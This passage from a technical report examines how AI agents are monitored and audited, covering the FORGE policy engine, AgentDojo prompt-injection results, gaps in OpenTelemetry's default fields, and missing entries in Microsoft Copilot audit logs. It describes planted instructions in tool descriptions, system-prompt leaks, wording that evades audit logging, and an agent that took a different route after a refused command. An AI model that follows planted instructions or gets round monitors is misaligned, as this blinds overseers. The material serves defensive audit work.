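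Even a faithful record can miss a violation, depending on how its facts are defined. FORGE lets an operator define a fact as "the classifier labelled this file secret" rather than "this file is secret". If the classifier misses a secret file, the fact still correctly reports the classifier's output, so the contract is satisfied and the theorem holds, but the secret can still leave the company.

### Extra and missing edges

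Because FORGE links each reply to the whole history, it can block harmless actions. If the assistant has read the XYZ file and the merger plans for a legitimate task, and the user then asks it to email a caterer about lunch, the policy blocks the email even though neither file affected the lunch order. Under these rules, extra edges can only add `Tainted` and `HasSecret` facts, so they can only add refusals.

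A missing edge has the opposite effect. If the graph lacks the link from the merger plans to the model's reply, `HasSecret` does not propagate past the file, and the engine does not block the email.

Preferring extra edges is safe only in rules where a dependency leads to a refusal. In some of FORGE's other policies, a dependency gives permission. The airline policy requires the user to confirm a change to a reservation, but it accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the message history without tying it to a particular reservation, so a "yes" about one booking could satisfy the rule for another. A policy for a coding agent refuses to publish code until a passing security scan depends on every edit, but the printed rules do not check which files the scan covered. Because a model's reply depends on its whole history, a passing scan of an unrelated folder would count as long as it came after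 the edits.

In these policies, extra edges can let violations through, and missing edges can block legitimate actions. More specific relations would help, such as one linking a confirmation to a reservation or a scan to the files it read. FORGE's retail policy already does some of this by letting an earlier confirmation carry over only if it belongs to the same order and the agent's proposal matches the action.

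### The AgentDojo comparison

Palumbo and colleagues ran a larger test on AgentDojo, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection in tasks such as online banking and travel planning. The agent used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They ran each configuration through the benchmark five times, with 949 attacked runs each time, or 4,745 per configuration. They tested each defence with and without repeat prompting, which restates the user's task after every batch of tool results.

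FORGE has two policies. One reproduces the rules of FIDES, an earlier system, and blocks consequential calls once the agent's context contains untrusted content. The other, the provenance policy, examines each call's individual arguments. After the agent reads an untrusted document, this policy still allows an email to an address that the user supplied, but not to one that appears only in the document. It also checks that the user asked for the kind of effect the call would have, such as a deletion.

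| Defence | Attack success, no repeat prompting | Attack success, repeat prompting | Tasks completed without attack, repeat prompting | Tasks completed under attack, repeat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 25.2% | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| FIDES policy | 1.5% | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Provenance policy | 1.7% | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

With repeat prompting, the provenance policy cut attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer of its ordinary tasks. The FIDES policy stopped attacks about equally well but reduced task completion far more. Palumbo and colleagues attribute the difference to FIDES's coarser tracking, which can let one untrusted document block later actions even when their arguments came entirely from the user. These rates were measured on an old model with one style of attack, and a newer model might follow fewer planted instructions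 even without a policy.

The 0.9% is 43 runs. In 33 of them, the attacker wanted the agent to invite someone named Fred to a Slack workspace, add him to a channel and then remove him. AgentDojo scores this task by the calls the agent attempts, so it counted these runs as successful attacks even though FORGE had refused all 110 calls. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added an effect-based measure, which counts such an attack as failed if the monitor refused every identifiable call towards the attacker's goal. On that measure, the provenance policy let through 10 of 4,745 attacks, or 0.2%.

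In all ten, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. This was the only kind of attack that FORGE could not stop, because the agent needed no tool call to carry it out. AgentDojo's check only searches the answer for the hotel's name, which could also appear in a warning, but the three answers that Palumbo and colleagues sampled did recommend the hotel. Repeat prompting, which restates the task, reduced the number of these successes from 36 to ten.

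Unlike the upload in run B, these ten attacks left evidence in the trace, because the final answer is a message that an auditor could read later. FORGE failed to stop them because it checks tool calls, not the text sent to the user. *Kairos* also treats harm done by an agent's reply as out of scope, although its monitor works at a lower level.

An operator could also hold the final answer for checking. In the OpenClaw deployment, FORGE checks replies between agents before delivering them. When a manager's agent asked whether Alex was free, the first reply mentioned doctor's appointments and a failed client pitch. One rule used a language model to check the text. The model judged that it gave reasons for Alex's absence, so FORGE rejected the reply. The second attempt gave only the available times. Palumbo and colleagues warn that such a check is probabilistic, and that missing one cleverly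 worded appointment is a privacy breach.

A hotel recommendation would be harder to judge because it depends on every review the agent read. A rule against tainted answers would therefore block nearly all travel advice. A useful check would have to distinguish a recommendation that the attacker planted from one that the genuine reviews support, and the graph has no relation for that distinction.

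### Where a value came from and what the user wanted

Without repeat prompting, three attacks succeeded through a tool call that the provenance policy allowed. The attacker asked for the most expensive hotel in Paris on the dates the user had requested. The policy accepted the hotel because it was in a trusted catalogue, but didn't check it against the user's price limit or request for the highest rating. A better rule could have blocked these bookings, because the trace contained the user's criteria.

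A record of where a value came from doesn't show whether the user wanted it used. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the right file name and a wrong one come from the same directory listing. FORGE's policy handles this case by finding the largest file in the listing and comparing it with the agent's choice.

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) isolated the problem with 50 attacks that used trusted values in ways the user had not authorised. A monitor that checked only provenance blocked none of them. The paper's own system, IntentFlow, also compares each sensitive argument with an "intent contract" and blocked all 50. A stricter check modelled on CaMeL, an earlier defence, also blocked all 50 but rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks.

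### Probabilities for uncertain facts

FORGE's rules use facts that are either true or false, so an operator who uses a classifier has to choose a cut-off for its probabilities. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, published in June 2026, gives an example of how this can fail. Suppose a policy forbids sending a company's confidential information to an outside service, and the agent's request depends on two user messages. A classifier gives the first message a 45% chance of containing confidential information and the second 25%. With a cut-off of 50%, the monitor treats neither message as confidential and allows the request. But the chance that at least one is confidential is about 59% if the two are independent, and 70% if they are never both confidential.

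The verifier in that paper keeps the probabilities, with a lower and an upper bound for each starting fact. It computes the highest probability of a violation that any correlation among those facts could produce. In one example, an agent runs a redaction tool on `a.txt`, combines the output with `b.txt`, copies the result and sends it to a vendor. There is a 90% chance that `a.txt` is sensitive, a 20% chance that `b.txt` is, and a 10% chance that redaction fails.

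The redacted text is sensitive only if `a.txt` was sensitive and redaction failed. If these two events are independent, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but if redaction fails only on sensitive files, it could be as high as 0.1. The combined file is sensitive if either part is. If the parts are also independent, the probability that it is sensitive is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 27.2%. The worst case is 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%, when the two parts are never sensitive at the same time. A monitor that blocks at 30% would stop the transfer only if it used the worst case.

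An exact calculation has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. The verifier instead tracks only individual and pairwise probabilities, which gives a bound that can be too high but never too low. On 197 sequences of shell commands, with a limit of 20%, it blocked the same runs that the exact calculation would block. An engine with yes-or-no facts caught about 72% of those runs, and a sampler that assumed independence caught 60%. The researchers took the correct verdicts from the exact version of their own model, with randomly generated probabilities, so the test shows that the approximation is close but provides little evidence of how well the model predicts real leaks.

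Probabilities help when the schema has a relation for the uncertain state. In the report.py example, the schema has no relation for what a script uploads, so a probability has nothing to apply to. The operator could add a relation, say `HiddenUpload(C)`, for every `run_script` call. If nobody knows how often scripts upload data, the only justified bounds are 0 and 100%, and the verifier would block every script. With the 2% rate from the earlier example, run A and run B get the same probability, so any limit blocks both or neither.

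The worst-case bound also grows quickly with the number of scripts. At 2% per script, it reaches 20% for a run with ten scripts and 100% for a run with fifty. If the uploads were independent, the probability for fifty would be about 64%. The researchers likewise report that the bound can drift to 100% over a long run even if every starting probability is small.

The verifier also assumes that an attacker cannot change the probabilities. A 2% rate from past traffic is a poor estimate once someone deliberately alters report.py. Finally, the verifier needs a rule for what each command does to the data. The researchers had to model some ordinary shell commands by hand, such as `xargs`, which runs other commands. They consider scripts that an agent writes during a run impossible to model in advance, but suggest that future systems could model them automatically as the agent generates them. That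 would not cover report.py, which was on the machine before the run began, unless the harness also saved its contents.

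## System prompts and tool definitions left out of standard telemetry

FORGE can check a tool call against its arguments and the message history because its wrappers hold both. Many operators rely instead on telemetry, the data that software sends out about its own operation. Standard telemetry for AI agents omits the arguments and message history unless someone turns on recording for them.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, so one company's monitoring tools can read data from another company's software. Its conventions for generative AI list the fields to record when an agent runs, calls a model or uses a tool. According to the project's *Inside the LLM Call*, several coding agents can export data through OpenTelemetry, including GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

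### Required, recommended and opt-in fields

OpenTelemetry stores each operation as a span, a timed record with a list of fields. Software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions always fills the required fields. It fills conditionally required fields when a stated condition holds, such as the application having supplied a value, and recommended fields by default. It fills opt-in fields only if the user asks for them. The table gives the main fields as of April 2026, from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

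| Level | Model call | Agent run | Tool execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Operation, provider | Operation, provider | Operation |
| Conditionally required | Requested model, conversation identifier, error type | The same, plus the agent's name, description, identifier and version | Error type |
| Recommended | Responding model, token counts, settings such as temperature, reason for stopping | The same | Tool name, type, description and call identifier |
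| Opt-in | System instructions, tool definitions, input and output messages | The same | Arguments and result |

System instructions are the operator's standing instructions, also called the system prompt. Tool definitions are the list of tools offered to the model, with a description and a set of parameters for each. Suppose a shop's support agent issues a refund. With only the default fields, the run might become these facts, where the numbers count input and output tokens:

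```
ModelCall(k1, "model-x", 1840, 35).
ToolCall(c1, issue_refund).
ModelCall(k2, "model-x", 1910, 40).
```

The earlier example rules are of little use on such a record. Without arguments, the `CustomerData` rules would never flag an email. Without message text, the approval rule would flag every protected call, including those a user had approved.

OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a blog post from the software company TrueFoundry, that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August. Wang adds that the conventions were still marked as under development and that recording message content was still opt-in.

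Current products treat tool arguments and results the same way. The December 2026 version of VS Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* lists prompts, responses, tool definitions, arguments and results as fields that Copilot exports only when the user enables content capture. Claude Code's traces are off by default. When an operator turns them on, they still leave out the user's prompts and the details and content of tool calls, according to Anthropic's monitoring guide.

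### Privacy, size and ways to keep part of the text

OpenTelemetry has good reasons for these defaults. Prompts and replies often contain personal or business data, and regulations may restrict where a company keeps them. An engineer investigating a slow server needs response times but not customers' messages, so the two kinds of data call for different access rights. The text can also be expensive to store or too large for a monitoring system to accept.

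The reasons for leaving data out of telemetry are stronger for some fields than for others. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information, and that system instructions, tool arguments and tool results may contain it. It gives no such warning for tool definitions, and advises against recording them by default only because they could be large.

Size is a weak reason to omit text that rarely changes. Suppose a system prompt and its tool definitions take up 20 KB, and the agent makes 300,000 model calls using them. Copying the text into every span would take 6 GB. Storing the text once and putting a 64-character reference in each span would take about 19 MB.

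For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and recording a reference to it in the span. The monitoring software can let the operator supply a hook, which is code that receives the instructions and messages before export. The hook should run for every call, so the operator can save the text even when the system discards the span, as often happens when systems keep only a sample of traces to save space. In the April 2026 conventions, the hook does not receive tool definitions, and the references have no common format.

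Recording only a version number for the agent takes less storage than recording the full prompt. An auditor can use the number to find the prompt if the operator kept the text of every version and changed the number with every edit. Recording a cryptographic hash of the prompt instead removes the second condition. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short code, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.

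Redaction replaces only the sensitive parts of a text, such as card numbers, while truncation drops everything after a certain length. Claude Code truncates fields longer than 60 KB by default, and marks each truncated field with its original length. Any instruction after the cut is lost, but an auditor can see from the mark that text is missing and treat the answers to questions about it as unknown.

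Opting in doesn't guarantee a complete record either. JamesNK's GitHub request *Improve gen_ai.tool.definitions with schema of different tool types* cites a Microsoft library that exported full definitions only for "function" tools. For other tools it exported just the type, because the conventions didn't specify how to represent them. Claude Code has an option to record tool output, but Anthropic says it records nothing for a call that raises an error. Claude Code can also export the complete system prompt, once for each distinct prompt in a session and again after it shortens the conversation. But this requires a detailed tracing mode that Anthropic recommends only for debugging.

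Capture settings can also differ between machines. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026) announced that administrators could decide whether Copilot captures content and whether developers can change that, and that the administrator's value always takes precedence over environment variables. But according to VS Code's later guide, some environment variables can still override the administrator's settings in the Copilot Chat extension, so it advises removing them from company machines. An operator who assumes that content capture was on everywhere could mistake missing text for an absence of messages. Recording the capture setting with each run would prevent this.

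In VS Code, turning on telemetry export can reduce what a developer sees. While export is off, a local debug panel captures full prompts and replies from Copilot sessions. Once export is on, the panel follows the content-capture setting, which is off by default.

### Disobeying or leaking the system prompt

Default telemetry includes token counts, so a longer system prompt can show up as a higher count even when its text is missing. This is only a clue, because prompts also grow for harmless reasons. In each pair of runs below, we assume the token counts and timings are the same.

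Suppose the shop's system prompt contains "Refunds are allowed" in one run and "Refunds are forbidden" in another. In both, a customer complains about a broken kettle and the agent calls `issue_refund`. Both runs produce the three facts shown earlier, but the agent disobeyed its operator only in the run where refunds were forbidden.

The smallest extra record that separates these runs is a version number or a hash of the system prompt. To reach a verdict, an auditor also has to know which prompt it belongs to, so the operator must keep one copy of each prompt. If the instruction had been to refuse refunds above £50, the auditor would also need the amount, which is in the tool's arguments.

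Detecting a leaked system prompt requires a record beyond the default telemetry. Suppose the prompt includes the lowest price a shop will accept, and a customer asks the agent to repeat its instructions. In one run the agent declines, and in another it reveals the price. Neither run has a tool call, and both replies are 40 tokens long, so the default telemetry is the same for both.

A hash of the system prompt can't distinguish the two runs because the prompt is the same in both. Hashes of the replies would differ, but they wouldn't show which reply contained the price, because even a reply that quotes half the prompt has a hash that looks unrelated to the prompt's. An auditor would normally need the text of both the prompt and the reply. Redaction can preserve this evidence if it replaces the price with the same placeholder in both texts, but not if it deletes the price.

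The operator can store less by deciding in advance what to look for. The hook could search each reply for the secret price and, if it finds the price, store only the fact `RevealsPrice(m2)`. That would distinguish the two runs without storing any customer's message. But the search would miss a price written out in words or hinted at, and nobody could search the replies again later with a better method, because the text would not have been saved.

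### Changed tool descriptions and planted instructions

Agents often use tools that other companies provide through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. The company that runs an MCP server writes its tool descriptions and can change them at any time.

Suppose the shop's rule is that the agent may use only tool definitions the shop has approved. The shop approved a tool named `track_parcel` with the description "Find a parcel by order number", but the provider later changes the description to "Find a parcel by customer name". The agent calls the tool once before the change and once after it. By default, VS Code records an MCP tool's name and a hash of its server's name. Neither depends on the description, so the two calls look alike.

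OpenTelemetry recommends recording a tool's description when the agent calls it, and a reader could use that description to tell the two runs apart. VS Code's list of exported fields doesn't include it. The description is also only part of the tool's definition. If the provider left the description unchanged but added a parameter for the customer's home address, the change would appear only in the opt-in tool definitions.

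A hash of the whole definition, recorded with each call, is enough for this rule, because the rule asks only whether the definition is one that the shop approved:

```
Checked(C) :- ToolCall(C, T), DefinitionHash(C, H), ApprovedHash(T, H).
Flag(C)    :- ToolCall(C, T), not Checked(C).
```

If the monitoring software fails to record a hash, these rules flag the call, so the gap causes a false alarm rather than a missed violation. The software must write out the definition the same way every time, because reordering the fields would change the hash. A matching hash doesn't show that the tool's code is unchanged or that it matches the description.

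An attacker can also put instructions for the agent in a tool's description. Suppose a customer asks only when an order will arrive, but the description of `track_parcel` now tells the agent to email the customer's order history to an outside address first. The agent calls `lookup_order`, then `send_email`, and answers the question. In another run, the description is harmless and the customer asks the agent to email the same history to an accountant. The agent makes the same two calls. The token counts also match, because the longer request in the harmless run offsets the longer description in the attack.

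Recording only the descriptions of called tools would not reveal this attack, because the agent never called `track_parcel`. The model receives the definitions of all available tools, so an instruction in any of them can affect how it uses the others.

A hash of the full tool list would distinguish the two runs and show that the list had changed since the shop approved it, but an innocent correction to a description would also change the hash. An auditor would need the text of the definitions and the arguments of `send_email`, which include the recipient's address, to establish that the agent carried out the planted instruction. The customer's request would help rule out that the customer had asked for the same email. Even then, the auditor would be inferring why the agent acted from the match between the instruction and the email.

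### What a hash can prove

If an operator produces a system prompt after an incident, an auditor can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the log. A match shows that the text is the one the software hashed during the run, provided that nobody could have altered the log since. An auditor can also tell, without reading the prompt, whether two runs used exactly the same one.

A hash can't restore lost text, and a mismatch doesn't show how much changed. If the harness inserts the current date into the system prompt, the hash changes every day even if the instructions don't. The operator can avoid this by hashing the fixed part and recording the date separately.

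Where the software computes the hash also matters. If a later component adds text before the prompt reaches the model, even a correct hash of the earlier version can fail to identify what the model read. Palumbo and colleagues leave this problem of faithful observation to whoever builds the instrumentation.

Hashes of short or common texts offer little privacy, because someone can hash likely candidates until one matches. By default, VS Code records hashes of MCP server names instead of the names themselves, but anyone with a list of popular servers could identify many of them this way. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, but then only people with the key can check for a match.

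### Missing prompts in GitHub workflow logs

Logs from real workflows have the same gap. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li et al., 2026) collects records of GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents on a schedule or in response to events such as a new issue. A developer describes the task, its permissions and its allowed outputs in a Markdown file, which GitHub's software turns into an automated job. The dataset covers 25,014 workflows in 5,051 repositories, with about 4.1 million run records and 562,877 non-empty log archives.

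These logs can include the agent's visible messages, its tool calls and the responses. They can also include the path and size of the file that held the prompt, but the prompt's full text is missing in the cases that Khelifi and colleagues quote. The researchers did not measure how often this happens across the dataset.

In one of these cases, an agent was sorting new issues and tried to publish a summary with a shell command. The system refused because a rule denied permission for the command `cat`. The agent wrote that it would try a different approach, and then reported that it had published the summary. The log shows the refusal and the change of method, but whether the second attempt was a violation depends on the prompt, which might have told the agent to stop after a refusal or encouraged it to find another way. Khelifi and colleagues caution that the agent's statements about its task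 are output and not a substitute for the prompt.

A different file size proves that the prompt changed, but some edits, such as replacing "£50" with "£90", leave the size the same.

The run record also keeps a commit identifier, which points to a version of the repository. If that version still exists, an investigator may be able to recover the workflow file from it. The dataset links each run to the version of the generated workflow file that the researchers found in their search, which may differ from the one that ran. A file in the repository also would not contain any text that the system added to the prompt during the run.

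Investigators also have limited time, because GitHub deletes the logs of public workflows after at most 90 days and the run records after 400. Khelifi and colleagues tried to download logs for about 2.45 million recent runs and found no archive for 821,672 of them, possibly because of deletion, access restrictions or unfinished runs. Another 1,070,338 archives were empty. That figure overstates the loss of evidence, because in an early check of 2,900 empty archives, 2,699 showed only jobs that GitHub had skipped. The researchers recorded a SHA-256 hash of every archive so that later users can check that their copy is intact, but an intact log still lacks the prompt if it was never recorded there.

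### Detecting anomalies from tool calls alone

*TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that works from an agent's tool calls and doesn't use the prompt. It learns stable patterns from normal runs, turns them into rules about how a task should proceed, and flags runs that break those rules. Its test scenarios come from healthcare and corporate procurement, where many tasks follow a set procedure. If a purchase normally requires a budget check before payment, a run that skips the check stands out whatever the prompt contained.

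With this approach, the operator needn't store system prompts or conversations, and an attacker can't manipulate the detector through text it never receives. Default OpenTelemetry data would be enough to check which tools the agent called and in what order. Checking whether the calls are consistent with each other, for example whether the agent paid the supplier it had vetted, would also require the tool-call arguments, which are recorded only if the operator opts in.

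But a detector that has access only to tool calls must classify the shop's two refund runs the same way, because the call is the same whether the prompt allowed or forbade refunds. It must also treat the email the customer requested like the one sent because of an instruction in the tool description, if the recipient and contents are the same. It may flag both emails if emails rarely follow order lookups, and will pass both if they are routine. It cannot detect the leaked price, because the agent revealed it without calling a tool.

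## File access and settings changes missing from Microsoft Copilot audit logs

In 2025, researchers found that two Microsoft products failed to record information that they should have recorded according to their documentation. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's documents and email, could summarise a file without recording which file it had used. Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom agents, did not record several kinds of change to an agent's settings. Administrators search both products' audit records through a Microsoft service called Purview. Standard telemetry also omits some fields, but it does so by design and its documentation lists them, so an operator can work out in advance which rules it can't be used to check.

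Customers had reason to treat the audit logs as complete. In the question session *Copilot for Microsoft 365 AMA* (Sarah_Gilbert, 2024), a customer asked whether an audit could show which company files Copilot had accessed. A Microsoft employee replied that all Copilot interactions were in the audit log.

### Copilot summaries with no record of the file

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was trying to generate audit records to test a new feature when he noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without recording the access. He then found that he could cause this by phrasing a request in a certain way. According to his account, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, this method worked on any file. The problem could also occur by chance, so employees may have unintentionally left gaps in the log.

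Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft the same day. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, although Microsoft still listed its staff as trying to reproduce the flaw. On 2 August Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from the next day.

Korman asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. Microsoft replied that it would not issue one because the fix would reach customers automatically. When he pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy, Microsoft answered that it had rated the flaw "important", one level below the "critical" rating that would require a number. On 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to notify customers.

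Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the start-up Zenity, had disclosed the flaw before Korman reported it. heise online's *AI assistant* dates his public talk about it to the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Copilot's audit records may therefore be incomplete for at least a year before the fix.

Customers had nothing to install, but a notice would have let operators mark the file references from before 18 August 2025 as incomplete and treat empty searches of them as inconclusive.

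### A missing event or a missing field

Reports disagree about what was missing. Korman writes that the audit log "is empty" in the failing case. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* also describes access that generated no entry, but Korman's post is the only report it lists. heise online describes an empty log entry, which implies that Copilot did write a record. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* gives the most specific account, which is that the audit event lacked the file's name.

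An earlier defect fits that last description. Microsoft's *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions*, a notice from 2024, explains that Copilot had been leaving the field for files empty in its audit records of questions about meetings. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (2024) describes the same fix for questions about recorded videos. An anonymous reader in an online discussion copied by frontpage also took Korman's screenshot of the failing case to show a Copilot event, though this is weak evidence.

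So Copilot most probably recorded the conversation but not the file, though Microsoft did not publish an explanation that would confirm this. If only the file reference is missing, an auditor can list the conversations that have no file attached and look for their text elsewhere, but if the whole event is missing, the auditor doesn't know there was a conversation to look for.

### A rule about who may obtain a file

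Suppose a company has a rule that only cleared staff may obtain the contents of `salaries.xlsx`, but someone has saved the file in a folder that every employee can open. Copilot can use only files available to the signed-in user, so it won't refuse any employee who asks about this one. The company therefore has to rely on the audit log to find out who obtained the contents.

Microsoft documents the relevant record, called `CopilotInteraction`. It holds the user, the time, identifiers for the prompt and the response, and a list named `AccessedResources` with an entry for each file, email or other item that Copilot used. When an employee opens a file directly, SharePoint, Microsoft's file store for companies, writes a `FileAccessed` event instead. A rule must cover both routes:

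```
Obtained(E, U, F) :- FileAccessed(E, U, F).
Obtained(R, U, F) :- CopilotInteraction(R, U), AccessedResource(R, F).
Flag(E)           :- Obtained(E, U, "salaries.xlsx"), not Cleared(U).
```

Sam, who isn't cleared, has three conversations with Copilot. In the first, Sam asks for a summary of the salary file and Copilot records it correctly. In the second, Sam obtains the same summary but the flaw occurs. In the third, Sam asks for help with the wording of a birthday message, which involves no file. If the flaw removes only the file reference, the log contains these facts:

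```
CopilotInteraction(r1, sam).
AccessedResource(r1, "salaries.xlsx").
CopilotInteraction(r2, sam).
CopilotInteraction(r3, sam).
```

The engine derives only `Flag(r1)`. Sam broke the rule in `r2` but not in `r3`, yet the two records differ only in their identifiers and times. The company could flag every conversation in which an uncleared employee used no recorded file. That would catch `r2`, but it would also flag `r3` and every other request for help with a birthday message. If the flaw had removed the whole event, there would be no `r2` record, and even this broader rule would miss the violation.

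Rules that don't name the file also fail when its entry is missing from `AccessedResources`. Each entry holds the file's sensitivity label and a flag for a suspected prompt injection in the file. Without the entry, a rule about confidential labels or planted instructions has no data to match.

### SharePoint's records and other copies

SharePoint's own access records would not have filled the gap. Korman explains that when Copilot reads a file for a user, the log by design contains a `CopilotInteraction` record and no `FileAccessed` event. He considers this correct, since the user did not open the file. The Copilot record is therefore the only one that connects Sam to the salary file. SharePoint's events could show that Sam also opened the file directly, but their absence would not show whether Copilot had read it.

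Turning on `FileAccessed` events for Copilot might not be enough either. Several participants in the discussion on frontpage argued that Copilot answers from a search index, which holds text extracted from the files beforehand. If so, the files are read when the index is built, not when Sam asks a question. Logging would have to happen where the index returns text, and record the user and the source document each time. This would log too many documents, because a search can return passages that the model never uses. One participant asked whether a common phrase such as the company's name would then add a million documents to the log.

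Fuller records also create a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show Copilot consulted a file, the opposing side in a lawsuit could demand that file, even if Copilot used it only briefly.

The text of the conversation offers a better chance of recovery. Microsoft 365 keeps Copilot conversations in users' mailboxes for compliance, separately from the audit log, and Microsoft directs administrators who need the text of a prompt to other search tools. An auditor who found salary figures in the reply stored for `r2` could conclude that Sam had obtained them, though perhaps from another document with the same figures. Office 365 for IT Pros examined these mailbox records after the fix and found that they also listed the files Copilot had consulted. The list appeared to be a recent addition, so older records may lack it.

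The text of a conversation may also be gone, because Microsoft lets a company set the retention period for Copilot conversations to zero days. Korman could not produce a screenshot of the logging gap he first found by accident, because Copilot had cut the older part of his chat history.

### Unrecorded settings changes in Copilot Studio

The second failure concerned the people who manage agents. Datadog, a monitoring company, came across it while studying how attackers could use Copilot Studio for phishing. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that four documented kinds of change left no event in the audit log:

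| Change to an agent | Possible harm if nobody notices | Logging after the October 2025 repair |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication settings | Anyone can use the agent without signing in | Inconsistent |
| Conversation-logging settings | The agent's conversations are no longer stored | Inconsistent |
| Sharing | Unintended colleagues gain access | Working |
| Publication | The changed version goes live | Working |

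Datadog noticed the gaps on 29 August 2025 and reported them on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced the problem by 15 September, rated it "important" and fixed the logging by 5 October. Datadog retested that month and found all four events in the logs. It had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft said in November that this one was logging as intended and changed the documentation to match.

On 13 November Datadog reported that the authentication and conversation-logging events were missing again. Microsoft said in December that it was developing another fix for mid-January. On 16 January one of the two events appeared some of the time. On 2 March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the behaviour. The two events were still unreliable when Knowles published eight days later. Both sides may have reported their tests accurately, since a cloud service can behave differently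 for different customers or from week to week.

These gaps disable detection rules that depend on the missing events. Datadog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Studio agent authentication modified* describes an alert for when someone changes an agent so that users no longer have to sign in. If Copilot Studio doesn't log the change, an alert based on that event won't fire.

A wrong event can have the same effect as a missing one. In the forum post *Copilot Studio Auditing*, sachinajjaplar (2026) describes changing an agent's authentication settings in a test account and finding an event for a changed icon. This is one user's test, and according to Microsoft's guide, a single action can trigger several events. If the label was wrong, the log recorded an icon change that never happened in place of the authentication change, and an investigator looking for authentication changes would have dismissed the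 event as cosmetic.

### Settings that control later records

The conversation-logging setting matters more than the other three because it determines what the log will contain afterwards. Copilot Studio can send an agent's conversations to App Insights, a separate monitoring service. Knowles describes a case in which someone with editing rights opens an agent to anonymous users, turns that logging off and publishes the agent. An outsider then extracts company data by questioning it.

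The editor turned App Insights off, so it has no record of the outsider's conversation. The audit log has no record either, because Copilot Studio writes a `CopilotInteraction` record only for signed-in users. The two settings changes therefore keep every later anonymous conversation out of both App Insights and the audit log.

If Copilot Studio had logged the changes, an investigator would at least have known when the conversation records stopped being complete. Suppose the operator's rules treat an agent's conversation log as complete from the event that turns logging on until an event that turns it off. If the turn-off event is missing, the engine keeps treating the log as complete and infers from an empty log that nobody used the agent. The closed-world assumption is then wrong for every conversation held while logging was off.

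Newer telemetry also depends on settings. Copilot Studio now automatically sends records of agent runs, replies and tool calls to Microsoft's administration and security services. But Microsoft states that these records cover only authenticated sessions and exclude agents that serve several organisations or have names longer than 42 characters. An operator who knows these conditions can mark the affected conversations as unknown if the log reliably records the settings that the conditions depend on.

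### Testing a log with known actions

Korman and Knowles both found missing log entries by performing actions and then checking the log for them. Korman was trying to produce ordinary entries and did not expect any to be missing. Knowles worked through Microsoft's documentation, which lists 21 kinds of event for building and managing agents. Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its authentication and logging settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes, the log showed only the agent's creation and a general record of a call to the service. They waited 24 hours, the usual limit for late entries, and searched again before concluding that the rest were missing.

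The method works because the tester made the change and so knows, without relying on the log, that it happened. If the record is missing and the tester has ruled out delays and search errors, the software failed to write it. Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, recommends sending Copilot one harmless, made-up prompt and tracing it through the system. If the prompt's text doesn't appear, the investigator checks whether auditing is on, whether a policy keeps the text, whether Microsoft documents the gap as normal, and whether the investigator's own account has permission to read the text, since text that one administrator can't see may still be in the system.

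A single failed test proves that the log is incomplete for that kind of action, but a successful test proves much less. If a service records an event 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, five tests in a row will all succeed about 17% of the time, and ten in a row less than 3% of the time. Repeating the test therefore helps detect faults that occur at random.

Repeating ordinary requests doesn't help testers find a fault that depends on how a user phrases a request. A tester could send 300 ordinary requests, find a correct record for each, and reasonably conclude that fewer than about 1% of such requests go unrecorded. But an employee who wants to avoid the log can use the wording that triggers the fault every time. Testers therefore have to vary the wording, though they can't try every possibility. Administrative changes are easier to cover because the documentation lists them,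 but those test results can also go out of date. Datadog's test succeeded in October, but failures appeared in November.

After the August fix, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot for a summary in the way that had previously triggered the flaw, and the audit record listed the files, so the fix worked for that request. Earlier records that lacked file names still lack them, because the software never recorded them. Copilot Studio has a similar gap. For September 2025, its log looks the same for an agent that someone opened to the public as for one that nobody changed.

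For the affected period, Knowles suggests that investigators search for people who signed in to Copilot Studio, created or deleted agents, or made calls to the service. This narrows the list of people to question but doesn't show which settings they changed. Investigators can also check an agent's current settings, although an editor could have changed them back.

To detect future gaps in the audit log, an operator could save a daily copy of every agent's settings and check that each change from one copy to the next has a matching event in the log. A change with no matching event would reveal a logging failure, but not who made the change. This check would miss a setting that someone changed and restored between copies.

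## RAS-Eval: tool side effects that appear only in the environment

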